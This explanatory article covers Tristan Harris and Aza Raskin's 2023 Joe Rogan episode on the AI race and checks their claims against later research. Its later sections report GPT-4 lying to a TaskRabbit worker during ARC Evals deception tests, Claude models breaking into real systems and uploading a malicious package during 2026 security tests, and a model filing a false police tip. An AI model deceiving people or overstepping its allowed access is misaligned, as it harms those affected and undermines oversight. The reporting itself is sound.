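# Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin on The Joe Rogan Experience #2076: the 2023 warning about the AI race

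## How two critics of social media came to warn about AI, up to November 2023

In episode 2076 of his podcast, *The Joe Rogan Experience*, released on 19 December 2023, the American comedian Joe Rogan spoke with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin for about two and a half hours about artificial intelligence (AI). Harris and Raskin are co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit that became known for criticizing social media. They warned that companies racing to release AI systems were about to repeat the failures of social media on a larger scale. Most of their argument came from "The AI Dilemma", a talk they had given to an invited audience in San Francisco that March.

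Rogan gave them a much larger audience. His podcast was the most popular on Spotify in 2023, and guests had hours to talk. That suited Harris and Raskin, who had complained in March that reporters covered chatbots as curiosities and missed the competition between the companies that made them.

### Harris, Raskin and the attention economy

Harris's interest in persuasion began in childhood, when he was an amateur magician, and later took him to Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, according to his biography on tim.blog (2019), the site of the podcaster Tim Ferriss. In 2007 he started Apture, whose software let readers open pictures, sound or an explanation from a link on a web page. Harris thought of it as an educational tool, but his customers, including The Washington Post and The New York Times, wanted to know how much longer it kept readers on their sites, as he recalled in *The peril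 (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris*, a How I Built This interview that aired in February 2024. He concluded that what a technology's makers get paid for predicts its effect on society better than what they hope for, and he later applied this rule to social media and then to AI.

Google bought Apture around 2011, and Harris joined the company. In 2013 he wrote a 144-page slide presentation asking his colleagues to respect users' attention, and sent it to ten friends for comment. The next day he saw about 40 people reading it at once, later 150, and by evening thousands. Google let him work on the problem as a "design ethicist". He took ideas to the teams behind the Android phone system and the Chrome browser and found a good deal of sympathy, but Google earned more the longer people looked at screens, and he concluded that he would make no more progress inside the company. He left around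 2015. His campaign, Time Well Spent, took its name from "time spent", the industry's usual measure of success. In June 2019 he testified on persuasive technology to a Senate subcommittee. Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* links to the hearing.

Raskin, whose father Jef started the Macintosh project at Apple, had invented infinite scroll, one of the features Harris was campaigning against. It keeps adding material to the bottom of a page so that the reader never reaches an end. Raskin explained the idea in 2022 on The Great Simplification, a podcast hosted by Nate Hagens. Search pages at the time ended in a button marked "more". Raskin reasoned that people who had scrolled that far had not found what they wanted, so they should not have to click to see more results. Ajax, then a new technique, could fetch those results without reloading the page. Social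 media companies later found that infinite scroll also removed a natural place to stop.

Raskin later helped found Mozilla Labs, the experimental arm of the organization that makes the Firefox browser. Since 2017 he has worked on the Earth Species Project, a nonprofit he co-founded that uses AI to try to decode animal communication. He was therefore not opposed to AI itself, and in the March talk he mentioned that he had just used ChatGPT to build himself a Spanish tutor in about 15 minutes.

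The two helped found CHT in 2018 and became hosts of its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. They became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix docudrama in which former employees of technology companies describe how their products hook people. It reached 100 million people in 190 countries, according to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who introduced the pair in March 2023. Rogan's audience already knew Harris as a critic of social media from two earlier episodes. He first appeared in 2020, in episode 1558, and returned in 2021 with Daniel Schmachtenberger for episode 1736. That episode's program notes describe Schmachtenberger as a founding member of the Consilience Project, an effort to improve public debate.

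### The technology in question

*The Social Dilemma* dealt with AI that ranks posts and videos people have made. In 2023, Harris and Raskin were alarmed by generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The best-known kind is the large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT.

A large language model is a program that its developers train to predict text. They give it a passage and have it assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure then compares the prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that word slightly more likely. After repeating this over a large part of the internet, the developers have a program that can continue almost any text plausibly. The same program can converse, translate and write software, because it can continue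 a question with an answer or a description of code with code that works.

Nearly all such models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Raskin told the San Francisco audience that a programmer could write one in about 200 lines of code. He was impressed that the same design could handle many kinds of data. Engineers can cut an image into patches, or a sound into fragments, line the pieces up like words, and train the model to predict the next one. Computer vision and speech recognition had been separate disciplines, but their researchers could now build on one another's advances. This was a large part of why the pair expected progress to speed up.

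Training a model produces a file of numbers. Harris told Rogan that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had cost about $100 million. In a passage that EssentiallySports quoted, he compared the file to an MP3, which looks like gibberish in a text editor but plays as a song in the right player. Nobody writes the numbers by hand, and nobody can tell from reading them everything the model can do, so developers find out largely by trying it.

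Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, without causing serious harm. The standard method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people grade a model's answers and further training makes answers like the highly graded ones more common. In the talk, Harris and Raskin compared this to clicker-training a dog and doubted that the trained behavior would hold when nobody was watching.

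### The calls from the laboratories and the March talk

Harris came to these worries late. Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good, had feared advanced AI for years and had warned him about the larger risks. He told them they were misguided because social media was the AI that had already wrecked the world.

Harris changed his mind after a set of phone calls. He said on The Great Simplification (2026) that in January 2023 people inside AI companies called him and Raskin to warn that a big jump in capability was coming with GPT-4, which was not yet public. The callers also said that competition between the companies had become dangerous, and they wanted the two men to use the platform *The Social Dilemma* had given them to alert Washington and the public. Harris asked why people already working on AI safety were not dealing with the problem.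 In a 2024 interview with How I Built This, he dated the calls to "late 2022, early 2023" and named the companies in the race as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He names no caller in either interview, so the story rests on his word. The callers were at least right about the jump in capability, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was far more capable than the model that first powered ChatGPT.

By Harris's account, he and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people in the field and built a presentation from what they heard. They gave it in New York, Washington and San Francisco to the best-placed people they knew, including national security officials, White House staff and journalists. The San Francisco presentation, given on 9 March 2023, is the one that went online. Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) describes the event as a private gathering of technologists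 and decision-makers. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later.

According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris opened by saying it felt as if it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer had called him from something called the Manhattan Project. Oppenheimer told him that the world was about to change and that the change was being handled dangerously, and asked him to help from outside. Harris added that Oppenheimer stood for a large number of worried people in the industry, some of them perhaps in the room. He later conceded that the parallel is limited, because only a few states can afford to make a bomb, whereas AI is more like calculus, which is available to everyone.

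Harris and Raskin said they wanted to "get ahead" of the technology before society came to depend on it. Social media had by then become embedded in elections, journalism and childhood, which Harris believed was why governments found it so hard to regulate. The pair said they had no full answer and wanted to give the audience a shared way of seeing the problem. They did pass on one request that they said they had heard from every safety researcher they asked, which was to slow down the public release of large language models but let research continue.

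Harris and Raskin focused the talk on harms from models that companies were already selling. Raskin also described the "AGI apocalypse", in which an artificial general intelligence, a system smarter than people across a broad range of tasks, improves itself and then carries out a careless instruction with fatal results. He called this "a significant and real concern" but set it aside. That choice fit awkwardly with the talk's opening minutes, in which Harris had quoted a survey of AI researchers on the chance of human extinction.

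Toward the end they turned to *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that about 100 million Americans watched in 1983. Immediately afterwards, a panel of experts and officials debated nuclear war on air. Raskin wanted something similar for AI, a nationally televised discussion between the heads of the laboratories, safety experts and civic leaders. Rogan could offer Harris and Raskin an audience, but not a discussion with the heads of the laboratories. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had been on the show that autumn in a separate episode.

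Harris and Raskin's conversation with Rogan differed from their March talk. According to Deciphr AI's *Joe Rogan Experience #2076*, a machine-made summary with quotations, they began with dolphins and whales and later discussed AGI and alignment, which they had set aside in March. They described the tests that ARC Evals, an independent group, ran to see whether a new model could deceive people or copy itself. OpenAI had made that work public only when it released GPT-4. They also discussed the risk that a rival state might steal a model, and they offered more remedies than before, such as the use of AI by Taiwan's digital minister, Audrey Tang, to find points of agreement among citizens.

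### The year before the episode

Much of this stemmed from the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. According to figures Harris showed in March 2023, it reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years and Facebook four and a half. (The ChatGPT number was an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS.) The public radio program On the Media traced the year's anxiety and enthusiasm about AI to that release, and noted that some of OpenAI's larger competitors had been holding back their own systems for testing. By March, Microsoft, which was reportedly investing $10 billion in OpenAI, was building the technology into Windows and its Bing search engine.

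On 22 March, less than two weeks after the San Francisco talk, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This was a broader demand than the talk's, because a pause in training would halt research as well as releases. Harris, Raskin and Wozniak signed the letter, but no major laboratory paused training.

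The Center for Humane Technology ran a workshop in Silicon Valley with leading AI researchers. In September, Harris and Raskin went to Washington for the first of the Senate's "AI Insight Forums", closed meetings at which senators questioned people from industry, universities and civil society. Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023) names four hosts, two from each party, including the Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer. The Hill's *Tech CEOs, senators talk risks of AI, need for ‘safeguards’* (2023) reported that more than 60 senators came to hear a panel of 22.

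Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) lists Harris and Raskin as invited speakers and describes what it was like to criticize Meta's language model in front of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The model was Llama 2, which Meta had let anyone download. According to Search Engine Journal, which cited The Wall Street Journal, Harris told the room that his organization had got the model to give instructions for making dangerous biological compounds, and Zuckerberg replied that similar instructions were already on the internet. Both statements could be true, and an anecdote could not settle the two men's disagreement about how much a model adds to what a determined person could find by searching.

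The nine forums had 165 guests in total, according to Fortune (2023). The last two, in early December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios" and national security, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*. The hosts then left the Senate's committees to write laws. President Joe Biden had acted sooner, signing an executive order on 30 October that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The order stayed in force until January 2025.

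On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company and had a duty to put its mission ahead of profit. About 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. In *I’m on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) said the threat weakened the picture of OpenAI's staff as independent people who were building for humanity first. Altman was back within five days. Mollman (2023) reported that he was "still a little bit in shock" in early December.

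Rogan and his guests discussed Altman's removal before the reasons for it were clear. One speaker recalled that the board had accused Altman of lying, and Deciphr AI links the exchange to speculation about what the company's systems could really do. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to remove him, gave a fuller explanation in May 2024. She said that after years of innocuous-sounding excuses, "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). Her account of trust breaking down over years lends little support to the idea of a secret breakthrough. But the episode did bear on the question Harris had been asking since Apture, whether good intentions can hold out against incentives. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but their decision was reversed within a week.

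## What they argued to Rogan in December 2023: social media, AI and the race

Harris and Raskin argued to Rogan that AI can do remarkable things, but that a powerful system optimizing for one narrow measure damages whatever the measure leaves out. They said social media companies had already run such a system on billions of people. Now AI companies were releasing far more capable systems, they argued, and competition kept any of them from slowing down alone. They cited the history of social media as evidence of where this would lead.

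### From animal communication to outrage

The conversation began with Raskin's Earth Species Project and what biologists already know about animals. Dolphins call each other by name. Deciphr AI quotes a story about a group of false killer whales that joins a group of dolphins each year to hunt. Each group has its own way of speaking, and when they meet "they speak a third different thing". Rogan and his guests also discussed a 1994 experiment in which researchers taught dolphins a gesture that meant "do something you've never done before". The dolphins could invent new behavior and do it together.

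This discovery didn't require AI, but Raskin hoped AI could go further, since a language model learns without a dictionary. One of the guests told Rogan that language is "sort of like a shadow of the world", and that a model which has seen enough of the shadow begins to reconstruct the world that cast it. If that works for English text, it might work for recordings of whales. This generality is also worrying, because a method that finds patterns in whale calls can find patterns in what keeps a person watching a screen.

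The guests then turned to the goals people give such systems. They argued that a country that pursues only economic growth neglects what the growth figures omit. They also argued that when a social network's only goal is engagement, meaning the time and activity people give it, personalized outrage is a very effective way to increase it.

A ranking system estimates how likely the user is to click on, reply to or keep watching each post it could show. It puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top, records what the user does, and uses the record to improve its estimates. If angry posts hold people longer, the system learns to show more of them, although nobody at the company decided to make people angrier. In the March talk, Raskin had said that anyone who attacked addiction, disinformation and poor mental health as separate problems would be "playing whack-a-mole", because he traced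 them all to the pursuit of engagement.

### First contact and second contact

Harris and Raskin called social media the "first contact between humanity and AI". They meant that people had been encountering AI in their feeds for years before ChatGPT. Raskin called the AI behind the feed "curation AI" because it selects from what other people have made. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *The death of consensus reality*, he described it as choosing what "hits the retinas and eardrums of humanity".

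In the March talk, Harris had said that humanity lost this first contact. According to The Singju Post, the damage he listed included information overload, doomscrolling, the sexualization of children, polarization and the "breakdown of democracy". He blamed the loss on how people had thought about social media. The companies said they were giving everyone a voice, connecting friends and helping small businesses find customers. Harris agreed that they were, but he argued that people who judged the technology by these benefits missed the underlying competition for attention until society already depended on the platforms.

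Second contact was with "creation AI", their name for generative AI. Harris saw the same pattern in how people talked about it. The promised benefits, such as faster writing and programming and help with scientific problems, were real, and critics pointed to separate problems, such as bias and lost jobs. He thought a race again lay behind these problems. The guests also described a danger that curation AI does not pose by itself. A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a generative model can create both the posts and the people who appear to have written them. Harris and Raskin spoke of "counterfeit human beings" flooding democracies.

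Social networks had competed for attention, but in the second race the guests said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Facebook and Microsoft were competing for market dominance. Each tried to win it by training a larger model and announcing that it could handle more languages and tasks. The guests also stressed that larger models gained abilities their makers had not planned, so a company that hurried might not know what it was releasing. Some releases could also "never be brought back", in a phrase quoted by EssentiallySports. Harris compared Facebook's practice of letting anyone download its models to putting a Taylor Swift song on Napster, the early file-sharing service.

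### The three rules of technology

Harris and Raskin summed up the pattern in three rules:

1. A new technology creates a new class of responsibilities.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy.

Raskin had illustrated the first rule in March with the camera. He said Americans had no legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras created a need for one, and the lawyer Louis Brandeis had to invent it almost from scratch. The first rule explains why few laws cover a technology when it arrives. The second explains why companies do not wait for new laws, and the third describes the consequence.

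The third rule is too strong as a general law. Computer makers have raced for decades to sell faster machines for less money, and customers have mostly benefited. A race turns out badly when the racers can leave other people to bear the harm, or when each racer would prefer a slower race but cannot slow it alone. Harris and Raskin believed the AI race met both conditions.

### Why two careful firms would both release

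This example, which is not from the episode, uses made-up numbers to show how the second condition works. Two firms have each finished a new model, and each can release it now or wait for safety tests. If both wait, each gets 3. If only one releases now, it takes the market and gets 4, and the other gets 0. If both release now, they share the market but suffer the consequences of selling untested products, and each gets 1.

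The table gives one firm's payoff under these assumptions and under two changes to them.

| Assumption | The firm's choice | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | Wait | 3 | 0 |
| Original payoffs | Release | 4 | 1 |
| A lone releaser shares the harm | Wait | 3 | 0 |
| A lone releaser shares the harm | Release | 2 | 1 |
| Every untested release costs 2 | Wait | 3 | 0 |
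| Every untested release costs 2 | Release | 2 | −1 |

Under the original payoffs, a firm does better by releasing whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, releasing gets the firm 4 instead of 3, and if the rival releases, it gets 1 instead of 0. Both firms therefore release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Neither has to be greedy or reckless for this to happen. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the core of what Harris and Raskin meant by a race.

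Suppose that the untested model does so much damage that even a firm releasing alone gets only 2. A firm that expects its rival to wait should now wait too, since waiting gets it 3, so mutual waiting has become stable. Mutual release is still stable, because a firm that waits while its rival releases gets 0 instead of 1. A firm's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If it puts the chance that its rival will wait at p, waiting is worth 3p on average and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Waiting is the better choice only if p is more than one half.

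Harris has described a similar change. In an October 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *The AI Doc* (2026), he said the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outgrows "the fear of me losing to you". In the example, the fear of everyone losing cuts the lone releaser's payoff from 4 to 2. The fear of losing to a rival corresponds to the payoff of 0 that a firm gets if it waits alone, which the cut doesn't change. So Harris's condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a chief executive who is frightened by the technology but doubts that the others are still has a reason to release.

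The last change starts again from the original payoffs and takes 2 from any firm that releases without testing, as a law that made companies pay for harm might do. A lone releaser now gets 2, and if both release, each gets −1. Waiting is now better whether the rival waits (3 against 2) or releases (0 against −1), so neither firm has to trust the other. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because in the original payoffs releasing gains a firm exactly 1 whatever its rival does. That threshold applies to the expected penalty, so if only half of the careless releases were penalized, the penalty would have to be more than 2.

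The real race involves more than two companies, and they decide whether to wait more than once. Repetition can help, since a company that breaks an understanding may lose the others' cooperation next time. Additional competitors make an agreement harder to keep, because any one of them can spoil it. The example also assumes that both firms would rather wait together than release together. A company would disagree if it thought that the public is the best tester and that early releases expose problems while they are still small. Such a company faces no dilemma, and Harris and Raskin would first have to persuade it that testing before release is worth the delay.

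### How much harm did first contact do?

Harris and Raskin assumed that engagement-driven feeds had gravely damaged society. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by changing what people see in their feeds, and found smaller and less consistent effects than "humanity lost" implies.

The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced some users' ranked feeds with feeds that put the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October to December, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People without ranked feeds spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Harris and Raskin's claim that ranking holds attention. They also saw less uncivil material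 on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. After three months, their polarization and political knowledge had not changed significantly.

Two related experiments on Facebook gave similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* summarizes the other experiment, in which researchers removed reshared posts. Participants then saw less than half as much political news and knew less about the news, but were no less polarized.

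*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a more targeted experiment that did find an effect on hostility. In the summer of 2024, the researchers had 1,256 American users of X, formerly Twitter, install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded, so the study did not need the platform's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

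Participants then rated their feelings toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compared each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. While scrolling, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group reported more, but neither difference appeared in the survey after the experiment. *Science* published a later version of the work in 2025.

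This is good evidence that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents, at least for a week in an election summer. It gives less support to the claim that outrage is profitable. The flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts, and pushing them down did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X or how often they reshared posts. Political posts did get more engagement than non-political ones, so a system that maximizes engagement may still spread hostility by favoring politics. But if a platform can reduce hostility without losing much engagement, the business incentive is a weaker obstacle than Harris and Raskin suggested.

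*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for why switching off the algorithm did nothing in 2020. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions to the right. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Users of the ranked feed had started to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped, so an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss what the algorithm has already done. The researchers found that switching in either direction had no effect on hostility between the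 parties or on users' satisfaction with their lives.

Harris and Raskin could also reply that these experiments changed the feeds of individuals inside a society that social media had already changed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes a version of this point about the 2020 results. If ranking rewards divisive posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write more of them, and everyone then sees the result, including people with chronological feeds. Experiments that change only individual feeds can't measure that effect. The objection is fair, but it leaves the largest claim, that feeds broke democracy, untested.

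The experiments measured adults' politics, but much of the public anger at Meta concerns children. By the end of 2023, 42 attorneys general were taking legal action against the company for allegedly fostering addiction among young users, according to a correction to Harris, Barcay and Raskin's *2023 Ask Us Anything*. Raskin testified in New Mexico's child-safety trial of Meta. According to the September 2026 show notes for Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan's *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, the company was accused of knowingly using addictive technology to steer children toward harmful content. As the inventor of infinite scroll, Raskin can explain to a court how such a feature works and why a company would want it, but measuring how much it harms a typical child takes data on children.

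### What carries over to generative AI

The race argument does not depend on how these disputes are resolved. Even if social media did no harm, two firms can be stuck in the example above, provided that each gains by releasing first and both lose if both release untested products. First contact adds a precedent in which well-meaning engineers built products with real benefits, competed on a measure that left out important harms, and met resistance to changing the products once other people relied on them. The same could happen with generative AI.

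The comparison with social media is weaker for the harms themselves. Social networks mostly earn money from advertising, so they earn more when people spend more time on them. A company that pays for a model to write software wants the job done quickly and will notice if the code fails. The pursuit of engagement is a danger in companion chatbots, but much less so in programming tools. The worst outcomes also differ. A feed does harm gradually, through what it shows to millions of people. The guests warned Rogan that a generative model might give one person step-by-step instructions for making a virus, and the history of social media can't show how likely that is.

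Generative AI can also repair some of the damage curation AI has done. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find the hostile posts, and it was about as reliable as trained people.

### Rogan's electronic butterfly

Rogan raised a different doubt, whether anyone could stop the race even if everybody understood it. Deciphr AI's summary includes the line "We're a biological caterpillar creating the electronic butterfly." The summary doesn't name the speaker, but Rogan has used the image in other episodes. In this view, people are naturally driven to make better and better machines, digital life may be the next stage of evolution, and no treaty or law would restrain that drive for long.

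The image combines a prediction with a value judgment, and the guests answered both. They responded to the value judgment by saying that there is "something sacred about Consciousness that we need to preserve". The metaphor is weak on this point because a caterpillar lives on as the butterfly, whereas people who build their successors might simply be replaced.

Harris and Raskin called AI "the largest coordination problem in humanity's history" but pointed to nuclear arms control as a sign that rivals can restrain themselves. That precedent is only partly reassuring, since Harris himself saw limits in comparing AI to the bomb. They also suggested that AI could help with the problem. DeepMind's AlphaGo had found moves in the game Go that human players had never considered, and an "Alpha treaty" might do the same for negotiations. This was a hope in December 2023, as they had no such system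 to point to.

The underlying disagreement was about what causes the race. If human nature causes it, as the caterpillar analogy implies, the payoffs are fixed and both firms will always release. Harris and Raskin thought it came mostly from incentives, which people had created and could change. One speaker described the solution as "love and changing the incentives", though a legislature can work only on the incentives. Somebody would also have to enforce the new incentives, and the guests asked Rogan whether he would trust companies, their chief executives or governments with that much power. They thought people would have to slow AI down or invent a kind of government they could trust.

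## Their claims about what AI could do, checked against evidence to 2026

How much everyone else should worry about two firms racing to release a product depends on what the product is. Harris and Raskin made a series of factual claims about what AI could do, some to Rogan and others only in the March talk. Researchers have since tested most of these claims.

### Abilities nobody planned

In the episode, the guests used a single artificial neuron as an example of AI's unexpected abilities. "There's one neuron that does best in the world sentiment analysis," one of them said, according to Deciphr AI. Sentiment analysis means working out whether a writer feels good or bad about something. The neuron comes from an OpenAI experiment that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a model on 82 million Amazon product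 reviews, only to predict the next character, and found that one of its 4,096 units separated favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. The model wrote happy reviews when they held that unit at its positive setting and mostly complaints when they held it at its negative setting.

"Best in the world" was true of the whole model, whose 4,096 units together set a record on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The single unit correctly classified 92.3% of another standard set of movie reviews, which beat a strong older method but not the record of 94.09%. Radford and colleagues also intended the model to learn about sentiment, and chose reviews for that purpose. Their discovery was that nearly everything it had learned about sentiment was in that one unit.

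Raskin went further in the March talk, saying that models keep failing at arithmetic as they grow, "and at some point, boom", they can do it. He said the same happened with answering questions in Persian, and that nobody knew why. Both examples appear in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of short sums, GPT-3 scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA did so below 68 billion. Harris supported this with a line he credited to Jeff Dean of Google, that there are "few compelling explanations" for such abilities. The line is from the same paper, and Dean was one of its 16 authors.

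Wei and colleagues also described a case where experts guessed wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its makers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general design and about three times as many parameters.

The main reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford, proposed that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p¹⁰.

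| Chance of getting each digit right | Average digits right out of ten | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. To a researcher who graded only whole answers, the ability would seem to appear suddenly. Short tests make the effect worse. On a 100-question test, the model that gets 60% of digits right would score zero more than half the time.

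Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a steady improvement. When they used more test questions, even the small models got whole answers right more often than chance. The Persian questions come from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the jumps reported on it appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

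Some sudden jumps in ability still appear when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two exam-style tests rose sharply once a model's prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports on small models, with each size trained from ten random starting points. The models gained certain abilities abruptly during training, when they learned which parts of a text to connect, and the timing depended partly on chance. An October 2026 overview, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still treats the suddenness as contested.

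Raskin's claim that "No one can actually predict when that'll happen" was too strong as a general rule. Where the underlying progress is smooth, developers can measure it and get some warning of a dangerous ability. An all-or-nothing score sometimes matters more, though, because a program that is 80% right is of little use to someone who needs it to work.

### Reading other minds

Raskin also said in the March talk that GPT's theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, had reached "the strategy level of a four-year-old" in 2020 and almost that of a nine-year-old by November 2022. He found it creepy that researchers had only just noticed.

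The ages came from the psychologist Michal Kosinski, whose *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) used stories that psychologists give to children. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what Sam thinks is inside. Models from before 2020 solved almost none of the 40 tasks. The January 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 70%.

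Small changes to the stories undid this success. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when the story said that Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average, just as a program that answers a hundred easy multiplications but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably not learned to multiply.

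Kosinski then made his test harder in the published version of his paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). A model earned credit for a story only if it got all eight variants right, including some in which the character's belief was true. The November 2022 model, which Raskin had placed near age nine, solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. Some of the remaining errors may have had little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found that models often missed common-sense facts, such as that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

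Stories are also an indirect way to measure strategy. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play games for points. In one game, the player is an employee who decides 150 times whether to work or shirk, against a computerized employer that anticipates what the employee expects. GPT-5 did about as well as people. Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's model and GPT-4.1 did worse, although GPT-4.1 caught up when the researchers had it predict the employer's move first. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 beat the human average. Raskin was wrong about the models of 2022, but within three years a model could match adults at the kind of strategic thinking he had in mind.

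### The vision-impaired robot

A model that can guess what people believe might also mislead them, and the guests gave an example in the episode. GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its notes that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

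The exchange with the TaskRabbit worker happened during the ARC Evals tests, with much help from the testers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined ARC's account in *Did GPT-4 Hire and Then Lie to a Task Rabbit Worker to Solve a CAPTCHA?* (2023). A tester had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the steps on the web, because GPT-4 could not browse. The testers had also told the model to reason out loud, which produced the notes. OpenAI reported that early versions of the model were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources on their own. GPT-4 did come up with the lie itself, which is fair evidence that a model will deceive someone when deception helps with its task.

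By 2026, models could operate computers without a person clicking for them. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

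The four cases are much stronger evidence than the TaskRabbit story of what a model can do unaided, but weaker evidence of deception, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them. In October, Anthropic reported a smaller case that did involve a falsehood. Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July. The site marked it as spam, and according to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

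### Biological weapons

The guests' gravest warning to Rogan was that AI could "collapse the distance" between wanting to make a "super virus" and knowing how. In the March talk, Harris had similarly claimed that ChatGPT had given 100 million people the knowledge to make nerve gas.

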